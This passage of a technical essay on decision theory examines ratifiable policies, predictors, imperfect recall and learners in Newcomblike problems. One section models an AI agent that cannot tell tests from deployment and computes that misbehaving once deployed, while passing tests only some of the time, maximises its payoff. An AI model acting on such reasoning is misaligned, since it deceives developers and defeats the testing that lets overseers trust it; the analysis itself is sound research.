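All the repairs so far depend on two assumptions: that dependants respond continuously to the agent's policy, with no sudden jumps, and that each position draws its action independently of the others. Cooper and colleagues give two problems, each of which breaks one of these assumptions. In both, the best policy is to abstain, but an agent who expects to abstain has a reason not to.

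### The poisoned wine

An agent receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor worked out whether there was a positive probability that the agent would drink it, and poisoned the wine if there was. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and abstaining is worth 0 either way.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent drinks. The predictor's dependence function jumps: F(*p*) is 0 at *p* = 0 and 1 at every higher *p*. An agent with any chance of drinking faces poisoned wine, so

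EU(*p*) = −100*p*,

which also gives the right value, 0, at *p* = 0. Never drinking is therefore the only ex ante optimal policy.

Suppose the agent expects never to drink. If it is the prediction, its action may decide whether the wine contains poison, but this doesn't matter because the real agent won't drink. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking it gains 1. Any nonzero credence in being real therefore makes drinking the better action, so never drinking is not ratifiable.

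No other policy is ratifiable either, unless the agent has the odd belief that drinking would make poison less likely. An agent with a positive probability *p* of drinking knows that the wine is poisoned and would rather leave it. With Halpern's red and blue boxes, the agent could adjust its odds until it was indifferent. Here no value of *p* makes the real agent indifferent, because it gains 1 by drinking if *p* is zero and loses 100 if *p* is positive.

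*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which outcomes depend directly on the agent's policy. It proves that a ratifiable policy always exists if this dependence is continuous, and notes that one may not exist otherwise. Lambert and colleagues proved a similar existence result for every finite game of imperfect recall. In those games the policy affects outcomes only through the actions drawn from it, so a tiny change in the policy's probabilities can't have a large effect.

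Never drinking even meets the derivative condition, since EU falls at a rate of 100 as *p* rises. That would make it ratifiable if the dependence function were smooth, but here the effects of single deviations don't add up to the effect of a small change of policy. The real agent gains 1 if only it deviates, and loses nothing if only the prediction changes. The loss of 100 requires both, and it is first-order only because the slightest chance of drinking changes the prediction completely.

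### The impossibility theorem

Cooper and colleagues use this problem to prove that no theory of self-locating beliefs that meets two conditions can always make the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable, whatever transformation functions the theory includes.

The first condition is that the theory is faithful. If a problem contains an exact copy of the agent that occurs with positive probability, the agent must give some credence to being that copy. It must also believe that, if it is the copy, taking an action makes the copy more likely to take that action than any other choice would. The second condition is that the theory is not fanciful, meaning it gives no credence to positions that have zero probability under the policy the agent expects to follow. Generalised generalised thirding meets both conditions wherever it applies.

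A theory could make never drinking ratifiable by giving up faithfulness. If the agent is certain that it is the prediction, it is indifferent between drinking and abstaining. But self-locating beliefs can't depend on the utilities, so the agent would have to keep the same beliefs if the predictor used a harmless dye instead of poison and the wine was worth 1 whatever its colour. It would still see no reason to drink, so leaving the harmless wine untouched would be ratifiable. The same thing happens if the agent accepts that it may be real but thinks that deciding to drink doesn't make it any more likely to drink.

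A fanciful theory would let an agent who expects to abstain worry that the wine is poisoned, although it knows that the predictor never poisons an abstainer's wine. With the stated payoffs, abstaining would be rational if the agent's credence in poison, conditional on being real, were at least 1/101. But never drinking is ex ante optimal as long as poisoned wine is even slightly worse than none. If the penalty were 0.01 instead of 100, the agent would need to be 99 per cent sure of poison, and to cover every penalty it would have to be certain. An evidential reasoner would be certain of poison on learning that it was about to drink, but this agent would have to be certain while expecting not to drink.

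The theorem still holds if the agent chooses a whole policy for the predictor to read. When the agent expects never to drink, its choice of policy makes no difference if it is the prediction, however the predictor transforms that policy. If it is real, policies that make drinking more likely are better. Cooper and colleagues also extend the theorem to theories in which an agent's existence can affect its beliefs about later events. One such theory is a form of halfing on which Beauty, before the coin toss, may think heads more likely than tails. Here, the agent's existence gives it nothing to update on, because every run contains exactly one prediction and one real agent. The extension only requires that the theory assign zero credence to anyone taking an action that has zero probability.

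### A staircase

A further result needs neither condition, as long as transformation functions take single actions rather than whole policies. A single dependant acts twice, choosing 0 or 1 each time. The agent gets 0 if the dependant never chooses 1, 1 if it chooses 1 once, and *w* if it chooses 1 twice. The dependant chooses 1 with the agent's probability of choosing 1, rounded down to a multiple of 1/*n*, so its dependence function is a step function with *n* steps.

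With *n* = 10, an agent whose policy is to choose 1 with probability 0.55 has a dependant that chooses 1 with probability 0.5. This policy is ex ante optimal for every *w* between about −0.22 and 0.18. Suppose that the agent's action goes through unchanged and that it expects the other action to be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Choosing 1 instead of 0 gains 1 if the other action is 0 and *w* − 1 if it is 1, an average of *w*/2. The agent would therefore prefer to choose 1 if *w* is 0.1 and 0 if *w* is −0.1, although the same policy is ex ante optimal in both cases.

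Because its beliefs can't change with *w*, the agent can be indifferent in both cases only if it believes that its action makes no difference. Different expectations about the other action don't help, since they remove the advantage for at most one value of *w*. The same argument applies to every mixed policy. A theory that makes the optimal policies in these problems ratifiable must therefore make all mixed policies ratifiable, including choosing 1 with probability 0.05, a probability that the dependant rounds down to zero.

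This holds however fine the steps are. A staircase with a million steps is almost identical to an exact copy, yet with an exact copy and *w* = 0, the only ratifiable policy is to choose 1 with probability ½. A small change of policy usually leaves the agent on the same step, so the belief that an action makes no difference isn't absurd here, but under that belief ratifiability doesn't rule out any policy.

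### Predictors that are almost as sensitive

To poison the right bottles, the predictor must distinguish an agent who never drinks from one who drinks once in a trillion times. Bell and colleagues doubt that predictors can usually be so precise. Even with the agent's source code, a predictor may not be able to extract exact probabilities. It can always estimate them by sampling, but its response then varies continuously with those probabilities.

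Suppose, then, that the predictor runs *N* simulations and poisons the wine if any of them drinks. It does so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which rises very steeply from zero if *N* is large. The policy is worth

EU(*p*) = *p*[101(1 − *p*)^*N* − 100].

Never drinking is no longer optimal, because if *p* is small enough, all the simulations will almost certainly abstain and the real agent will occasionally enjoy safe wine. The last column of the table gives the expected loss from using the same policy against the original predictor, which detects any positive probability of drinking.

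| Simulations | Best probability of drinking | Expected utility | Loss against the original predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 200 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| 10 | about 1 in 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.05 |
| 100 | about 1 in 20,000 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 2 million | 0.00000025 | 0.00005 |

In each case the best policy is also the only ratifiable one. With 100 simulations, the agent's credence in being real is 1/101. Drinking gains about 0.5 if the agent is real and loses about 0.005 if it is a simulation, because a simulation that drinks poisons wine that the real agent has a small chance of drinking. The agent is 100 times as likely to be a simulation as to be real, so the two effects cancel.

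An agent who expected never to drink would still want to drink, for the same reason as before. But now the agent would be right, since a planner would also give drinking a small positive probability. As *N* grows, the best policies converge to never drinking, even though the earlier convergence theorem for continuous functions doesn't apply. (However many simulations the predictor runs, it will almost always miss a probability of drinking that is close enough to zero.) The agent's credence in being real also shrinks towards zero. Carrying these beliefs over to the original problem would make the agent certain that it was the prediction, which would violate faithfulness.

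An agent with imprecise control over its actions also avoids the conflict. If there is always some chance that its hand will slip, its true probability of drinking is never exactly zero, and a predictor that takes this into account always poisons the wine. An agent that knows this doesn't want to drink, so trying to abstain is both optimal and ratifiable.

However, making the predictor unreliable doesn't by itself remove the conflict. Suppose the predictor catches a possible drinker only one time in ten, but does so equally often however small *p* is. The policy is then worth −9.1*p*, so never drinking is still best and still not ratifiable. The conflict depends on whether the predictor's response jumps at *p* = 0.

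A predictor that inspects code might produce such a jump. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers programs that can read one another's source code and have private sources of randomness. No general procedure can determine whether a program's output depends on its private random numbers, so the paper's programs check whether a simulated program accesses those numbers at all. A cautious predictor could similarly poison the wine whenever the agent's program uses a random number, or whenever the predictor can't prove that the agent will abstain. That would be a sharp threshold, but it would depend on how the program was written. Two programs that never drank could receive different wine. The framework of dependence functions doesn't allow this, because dependants can respond only to the agent's policy.

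So the theorem shows that no acceptable theory of self-locating beliefs covers every problem that can be written down, but it has little bearing on how an agent would fare against a predictor that samples. A defender of the simulation approach can consistently dismiss the wine problem as idealised while relying on perfect copies in Newcomb's problem, because smoothing out the jump removes the conflict over the wine, whereas making the copies slightly imperfect doesn't affect the case for one-boxing.

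### A shared coin

In the second problem, two boxes are on offer at $1 each, and a predictor runs one simulation of the agent. The predictor puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't buy, or in a random box if the simulation buys neither. As long as the simulation randomises independently of the agent, the best policy is to buy a box chosen by a fair coin, which earns 50 cents on average and is ratifiable.

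Now suppose the simulation and the real agent use the same coin. They always take the same action, so every box the real agent buys is empty. A policy that buys with probability *p* is worth −*p*, so the best policy is to abstain.

Inside the problem, abstaining never looks best, whatever the agent expects of itself. To see this, compare it with the average value of buying box 1 and buying box 2. If the agent is real, exactly one box holds $3, so this average is 50 cents, against nothing for abstaining. If it is the simulation, the average equals the value of abstaining, because each of these choices fills one box and abstaining fills either with equal probability. Let *q* be the agent's credence in being real. The average advantage of buying is then

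*q* · $0.50,

so at least one box must be better than abstaining by that much. With even credences, that is 25 cents.

This case is worse for CDT than the poisoned wine, where an agent with a fanciful belief in poison would abstain. Here, no belief about which box is full would lead the agent to abstain, provided it gives some credence to being real and thinks that its action would then go through unchanged. Cooper and colleagues point out that giving up ratifiability doesn't help either, since the agent still wouldn't abstain even if it had a false expectation about its own actions.

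The only ratifiable policy is still to toss the coin and buy. A real agent who expects to do this thinks each box has an even chance of being full, because CDT does not treat the agent's choice as evidence about what the simulation chose. The agent therefore expects to gain 50 cents from either box, but loses a dollar every time.

The theorem about exact copies fails here because the real agent and the simulation no longer deviate one at a time. Suppose an agent who always abstains starts buying box 1 with a small probability ε. With independent coins, the change mainly adds cases where the real agent buys while the simulation abstains, which raises expected utility at a rate of 50 cents per unit of ε. With a shared coin, they always buy together, and expected utility falls at a rate of $1 per unit of ε. CDT accounts only for the first kind of deviation. The agent could account for the second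 by treating its choice as determining both actions, as functional decision theory does, but that would change how it evaluates actions rather than its self-locating beliefs.

### When are random choices shared?

A mixed strategy settles all of a player's choices with a single random draw, while a behavioural strategy uses a fresh draw for each choice. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) illustrates the difference with a forgetful player who takes two penalty kicks. One mixed strategy is to kick left both times or right both times, with equal probability. According to the paper, behavioural strategies are more natural for forgetful players because they require no memory.

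But a simulation can repeat the real agent's draw without memory. Computer programs usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and a predictor that has the program and the seed can reproduce every choice. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs receive their random numbers as inputs, so a program that simulates another can control which numbers the simulated program uses. The predictor can therefore determine whether the coins are independent.

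They don't have to be shared every time to cause trouble. Suppose the predictor has the agent's seed with probability *c*, and otherwise the simulation's draw is independent. Always buying, with an even split, is then worth

(1 − *c*) · 0.50 − *c* · 1 = 0.50 − 1.50*c*.

If *c* is more than one third, abstaining is best, but CDT still recommends buying because the comparison inside the problem doesn't depend on *c*. At *c* = ½, the predictor correctly predicts which box the agent will buy 75 per cent of the time and the agent loses 25 cents on average, as in the original Adversarial Offer. This conflict therefore doesn't depend on a perfect predictor or a sharp threshold, unlike the one over the wine. To avoid it, the agent needs a source of randomness that the predictor fails to copy at least two thirds of the time.

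## Two copies who must match, and agents that learn: what ratifiability does and does not guarantee

Over the wine and with the shared coin, the best policy fails the test of ratifiability. There are also simple games in which the best policy passes, but so do much worse ones. Suppose two exact copies of an agent each choose A or B, tossing separate coins if they randomise. They get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the agent's policy is to choose A with probability *p*, it is worth

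EU(*p*) = 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Either copy, if it expects to follow this policy, values A at 2*p* and B at 1 − *p*. The advantage of A is 3*p* − 1, half the slope of EU, as the theorem about exact copies requires for two positions. Three policies are ratifiable.

| Probability of A | Ex ante expected utility | Value of A to one copy | Value of B to one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
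| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mixed policy is the worst one available, like Dorothea's policy of cooperating with probability 0.36. Always choosing B is also suboptimal, but it is a local maximum, so small changes make things worse. The agent would have to raise *p* above 2/3 to do better.

If the prize for matching on A rises from 2 to a million, a copy that expects the other to choose B still gets 1 by choosing B and nothing by choosing A. Always choosing B therefore remains ratifiable however large the prize, even though it now yields 999,999 less than matching on A. The larger prize does make the policy fragile, because a copy would switch to A if it thought the other had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing A.

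An evidential reasoner with double-halving beliefs would avoid B here, because she would compare policies for both copies at once. But she can do that only if she can't tell the two positions apart. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a player chooses left or right twice, and forgets her first choice before making the second. She gets 1 for going left twice, a larger prize for going right twice, and nothing otherwise. Since she always knows which turn it is, she reconsiders one turn at a time even under EDT, so going left twice is ratifiable however large the prize for going right twice is.

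### When a ratifiable policy exists

Halpern proved that a ratifiable act always exists if the agent can randomise and two conditions hold. First, the outcome of a mixture of acts must be the corresponding mixture of their outcomes, so that randomising carries no penalty. Second, the probabilities of the states given that the agent mixes two acts must be the weighted average of their probabilities given each act, so that randomising provides no evidence of its own.

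The proof resembles Nash's proof that games have equilibria. Each policy *x* that the agent might expect to follow has a set of policies that would then look best. A policy is ratifiable if it belongs to its own set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if these sets are never empty, contain every mixture of their members, and don't change abruptly as *x* varies.

Mixing contributes to this argument in two ways. It provides intermediate options between the pure acts, so an agent in Halpern's game of red and blue boxes can move gradually from expecting red to expecting blue and stop where it is indifferent. It also makes the best sets convex, because a mixture of two equally good acts is just as good as either. This second step fails when a simulated agent's whole policy is transformed, because a mixture of two policies can then be worse than either.

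Both of Halpern's conditions are needed. Suppose the agent in the game of boxes has to pay $1 to use a coin. If it expects to mix evenly, each box is worth $500 and tossing the coin is worth $499, so it would rather pick a box without tossing. If it expects any other mixture, it would rather pick the box more likely to be full. If it expects to pick a particular box, it would rather pick the other one. So no policy is ratifiable, and this would be true even if the fee were one cent.

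In Halpern's own example of the second condition failing, a predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it foresees randomising. An agent who expects to randomise then wants to take red for certain, but an agent who expects to take red wants blue. Harper called cases without a ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and was content for the theory to give no advice in them. Halpern disagrees about the case with a fee for randomising, which he thinks is not far-fetched because randomising takes mental effort.

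Ratifiable policies can exist even when the condition on evidence fails. In the version with three samples, Theodora violates the condition because she cooperates with probability 0.81 when Dorothea's policy is 0.88, while the weighted average of her responses to the two pure policies is 0.75. That problem still has ratifiable policies because Theodora responds continuously to Dorothea's policy.

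### Choosing among ratifiable policies

If several policies are ratifiable, an agent needs some way to choose among them. Schwarz considers two rules. Under the first, the agent picks the ratifiable policy with the highest expected utility by its present beliefs. Under the second, it picks the one with the highest expected utility on the supposition that it chooses that policy.

The two rules can lead to different choices in the matching game. Suppose a copy initially thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to choose B. On those beliefs, A is worth 0.4 and B 0.8, so under the constraint rule it chooses B. Under the other rule, it compares 2 for matching on A with 1 for matching on B, and chooses A.

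Skyrms proposed that the agent should let its beliefs evolve instead. It starts with some credence in each option, becomes slightly more confident that it will take whichever looks better, recalculates, and repeats this until nothing changes. A copy that starts undecided between A and B values them at 1 and ½, so it moves towards A. But the result depends on the payoffs. Suppose three copies get 3 if they all choose A, 2 if at least two of them choose B, and nothing otherwise. If a copy expects each of the others to choose A with probability *p*, the advantage of A is *p*(7*p* − 4), which is negative at *p* = ½. Copies that start undecided therefore all end up choosing B and get 2 instead of 3. Schwarz grants that starting from indifference can lead to a poor equilibrium, though his intuitions about such cases are not strong.

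Halpern remarks that the conditions in his theorem also ensure that Skyrms's process converges. The fixed-point theorem alone doesn't establish convergence, because it guarantees that the process has a fixed point but not that the process will reach it.

Schwarz's preferred solution is to count states of indecision as options. He argues that deliberation, strictly speaking, ends in a state of mind and not in an act, and that being undecided in certain proportions is one such state. The options then include every mixture, so at least one is usually ratifiable, and the rule that evaluates each option on the supposition that it is chosen directly selects the best of Skyrms's resting places. In the example of the black and white boxes, it selects indecision weighted heavily towards the white box over opening neither. Schwarz isn't fully convinced, because someone could punish indecision just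 as a predictor can punish randomising.

A causal theorist also has reason to be wary of the second rule. Imagine an agent who is certain of being real and has to press one of two buttons. A predictor has put $1 behind whichever button it foresaw the agent pressing, and if that was the first button, it also paid $100 into the agent's account. Each button is ratifiable. The rule favours the first, $101 to $1, but pressing it doesn't cause the $100 payment. So the dispute over Newcomb's problem reappears in the choice among ratifiable policies. If the agent instead thinks it is equally likely to be real or to be the simulation on which the prediction is based, only the first button is ratifiable, and the difficulty goes away.

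When the number of positions depends on the policy, an agent can also go wrong by choosing the ratifiable policy that it would value most while following it. Suppose action A ends a problem with a payoff of 20. If the agent takes B, a fair coin flip either ends the problem with nothing or brings the agent to a second position that it can't distinguish from the first, where B yields 36 and A yields nothing. Always taking A has an ex ante expected utility of 20 and always taking B has 18, and both policies are ratifiable under CDT with GT. But an agent who expects always to take B has credence ⅔ in the first position and ⅓ in the second, so it values its policy at ⅔ · 18 + ⅓ · 36 = 24. An agent who expects always to take A values its policy at only 20, so comparing these valuations would favor the worse policy. The comparison has to use ex ante expected utility, just as the absent-minded driver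 should not treat his valuation of 8/5 at an exit as the value of the trip.

Knowing its own policy removes most of the correlations that an EDT agent relies on to do better than CDT. Suppose a copy in the matching game knows that it uses its own coin to choose B with probability 0.99 and A with probability 0.01. If it finds itself choosing A, it learns only how its coin landed. The other copy still chooses A with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is 0.02 for A and 0.99 for B, as in the causal calculation. For the same reason, such an agent would defect against a twin with a separate coin, and would take both boxes if Newcomb's predictor knew its odds but not how its coin would land. The correlation survives if the coins are shared or the predictor can foresee how they land. Otherwise, an EDT agent keeps its advantage only if it evaluates whole policies before assuming that it follows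 any one of them.

### What each kind of policy costs to find

When every dependant is an exact copy, the ex ante expected utility is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, such as 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)². Tewolde and colleagues use this to translate questions about policies into questions about maximising polynomials. They also show that any polynomial over the permitted probabilities is the ex ante expected utility in some decision problem, so neither kind of question is easier in general.

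| Policy | Corresponding point of the polynomial | Difficulty of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal | Global maximum | NP-hard |
| Ratifiable under EDT with double halving | Best choice of probabilities for each group of indistinguishable positions, with the other groups held fixed | PLS-complete if the number of actions per group is bounded |
| Ratifiable under CDT with GT | Point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum | CLS-complete |

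PLS and CLS are classes of search problems that always have a solution, which one can look for by repeated local improvement. PLS covers improvement in discrete steps. CLS covers improvement along a smooth slope, and computer scientists believe it is the easier of the two. Neither is thought to be as hard as NP-hard problems, but nobody knows a fast method for every case in either class if the answer has to be very precise. When less precision is enough, there is a fast method for CDT with GT. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives one for EDT too, but only if the number of actions is bounded.

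Finding the best policy is still hard even when an answer within a tenth of the full range of payoffs is good enough. Checking that a policy is ratifiable is also easier for CDT, which only requires comparing single actions, whereas EDT may require maximising a polynomial for each group.

Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under EDT with double halving, and every policy ratifiable under EDT with double halving is also ratifiable under CDT with GT. But a ratifiable policy can be worth less than the optimal one. One example is the player who earns 5 for L, then R, then X, and 1 for R at once and then Y. Always playing C and X is worth 0 and is ratifiable only under CDT with GT. Always playing R and Y is worth 1 and is ratifiable under both theories, since changing either choice alone would not help. The best policy mixes L and R evenly and then plays X, which is worth 5/4.

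CDT has another advantage when there are opponents. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a forgetful striker who must choose a side twice without knowing which choice she is making. She wins 3 if her choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way, and loses 1 otherwise. Suppose the goalkeeper dives each way half the time. A striker who mixes evenly averages 0, but one who always picks the same side averages 1, so a striker following EDT prefers to always pick the same side. The goalkeeper would then learn to dive to that side, and she would want to switch to the other. This game has no equilibrium under EDT, but it has one under CDT, in which both players mix evenly, because a striker who expects her other choice to be random can't gain by changing this one. Lambert and colleagues, whose existence proof covers such games, acknowledge that the one-action approach sometimes keeps equilibria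 that seem unrealistic.

Finding a true optimum takes a lot of computation in practice. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tested Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum when it finishes, on 61 problems, and it finished on only 28 per cent of them. On a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, Gurobi took over four minutes, while regret matching took about a second. In the reported cases where Gurobi finished, the methods that look only for ratifiable policies also found the optimum. But the paper also constructs a problem in which all of those methods end up at a ratifiable policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

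The simulation problems in this collection model a developer testing an AI agent before deployment. In a small one, an agent gets 10 for misbehaving once deployed and 1 for behaving well. The developer runs a test with probability 4/5, and after a pass runs a second with the same probability. If the agent misbehaves in a test, it gets nothing and is never deployed. It can't tell tests from deployment. If it behaves well with probability *g*, its policy is worth

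(1/5 + 4*g*/25 + 16*g*²/25) · (10 − 9*g*).

Setting the slope to zero shows that the best policy for this agent is to behave well about 55 per cent of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always misbehaving is worth only 2.00, but it is also ratifiable, because an agent that expects to fail any other test has little reason to pass this one. So a developer who knows only that the agent's policy is ratifiable can't tell whether testing will make the agent behave well about half the time or never.

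### Learners that settle only on ratifiable policies

An agent may arrive at a ratifiable policy without any concept of ratifiability. Bell and colleagues showed this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They use the term "Newcomblike decision processes" for problems in which results depend directly on the agent's policy.

Their motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers randomly choose each day whether it drives carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so the comparison may well favour careful driving. But once such cars are common and known to be careful, people start cutting them off. The experiment measured the effect of careful actions while the car's reputation stayed the same, but a careful policy changes that reputation.

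Value-based learners estimate how much reward each action brings in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one under two conditions. First, the learner must become greedy in the limit, so that the probability of taking a clearly inferior action goes to zero. Second, its estimates must become accurate if its policy converges. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the second condition when the world's response varies continuously with the policy, the learner keeps exploring, and its learning rates are suitable.

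To see why, suppose the policy settled on some π that gives positive probability to an action *a*, although another action *b* does better given π. As the policy settles, the estimates approach the true values under π, so from some point on the estimate for *b* stays above the one for *a*. A learner that is becoming greedy must then choose *a* less and less often, so its policy can't have settled on π. This holds even if π never takes *b*, because the learner finds out how good *b* is by exploring.

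The theorem does not guarantee that the policy the learner settles on is good. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and taking both boxes adds 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing. Always one-boxing is worth 10 and always two-boxing is worth 5, but only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the learner can settle only on two-boxing. In the matching game, the theorem does not rule out the learner settling on B.

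A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that all the actions it actually takes are equally good. Every pure policy meets this condition. Such a learner could keep one-boxing forever because it never learns that two-boxing would pay 5 more, and it would earn twice as much as a learner that explores more.

These learners are in the position of an agent certain of being real, since they record only what follows from real actions. Suppose the predictor worked by running the learner, and the learner also recorded each simulated choice with the reward the real agent then received. Half of the recorded choices would be simulated. One-boxing would gain 10 in the simulated half and lose 5 in the real half, an average advantage of 2.5, so the learner could settle on one-boxing. Counting each recorded choice once weights the positions as GT does. The policy a learner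 converges to therefore depends on which choices its data include as well as on how it updates its estimates.

### When learning never settles

A ratifiable policy can exist without a learner ever reaching it. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death forecasts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits there. The agent gets 10 if it chooses the other city and nothing if they meet. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. This is also the best policy, with an expected payoff of 5. But a common type of learner, ε-greedy, takes the action with the higher estimated payoff except for a small chance ε of exploring. It never mixes evenly, so it can't converge.

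The learner might still visit the two cities equally often in the long run. Bell and colleagues prove that if the long-run frequencies of such a learner converge, all the actions it keeps taking must have the same value when it takes them for certain. Damascus and Aleppo meet this condition, because going to either city for certain is worth 0. But visiting each city half the time doesn't earn the learner 5 per round, because its policy heavily favours one city at any moment, and Death responds to the policy. With a 1 per cent chance of exploring, it earns about 0.2 per round.

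Softmax learners can mix evenly. They choose actions with higher estimates more often, and favour the best one more strongly as a "temperature" parameter falls over time. Bell and colleagues changed the reward for meeting Death in Aleppo from 0 to 5. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is then to go to Aleppo with probability ⅔. They lowered the temperature as *n*^(−α) over 5,000 rounds, with 20,000 runs for most values of α and 510,000 for some values just above ½. The learner reliably found the mixed policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. The chance of finding it had an unexpected kink at α = ½, which persisted across their experiments.

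Slow cooling doesn't always help. In Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem, three actions form a cycle, and each action's reward rises with the probability that the agent takes the next one. Near an even mixture, each action also gets a bonus proportional to its own probability. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, but if one action becomes slightly more likely than the others, its bonus grows and the learner shifts further towards it. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose temperature goes to zero almost surely doesn't converge on this problem. The instability is like Dorothea's at 0.36, except that the learner has no other ratifiable policy to move to.

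Their last example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. They conjecture that softmax learners don't converge in this game, and that even the long-run frequencies of an ε-greedy learner's moves don't converge. They ran each type of learner five times. With ε at 0.01, the ε-greedy learner moved from one favourite move to the next in ever longer cycles.

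In this game, a learner does better if it fails to converge to the ratifiable policy. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often, and it is worth (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3, less than any other policy. Always playing rock guarantees a draw, so it is worth 0, but it is not ratifiable, because an agent who expects to play rock would rather play paper. An ε-greedy learner with ε at 0.01 nearly always draws, whichever move it currently favours, and loses only about 0.09 per round, less than a thirtieth of what it would lose if it learned the ratifiable policy.

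### Comparing whole policies

A learner could avoid these problems by estimating the value of each policy instead of each action. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners usually end up with the best policy among those they consider. They call their own analysis a step towards value-based learners that can detect and correct these failures.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies. Infra-Bayesian agents allow for uncertainty they can't assign probabilities to, and choose the policy with the best worst-case expected value. This agent calculates the value of each policy in a grid of candidates, then samples an action from the best one.

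Aryal and colleagues tested the approach on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. A predictor of accuracy α fills the opaque box with probability *p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α, where *p* is the agent's probability of one-boxing. The policy's value changes at a rate of 10(2α − 1) − 1 as *p* increases, so one-boxing is best if α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. They report that the approach is also optimal in the matching game and in the uneven version of Death in Damascus, where the best policy is mixed.

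The worst-case rule plays no part in the Newcomb result. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so there is a single hypothesis, and its worst case is its expected value. The agent one-boxes because it calculates the ex ante expected utility of each policy, as an evidential planner would. Because the agent already knows the payoffs and the accuracy, the experiment doesn't test learning. An agent that didn't know how the predictor responds would have to keep to different policies for long enough to see the predictions change. If it only tried a different action now and then, as value-based learners do, it would learn only that two boxes contain more than one.
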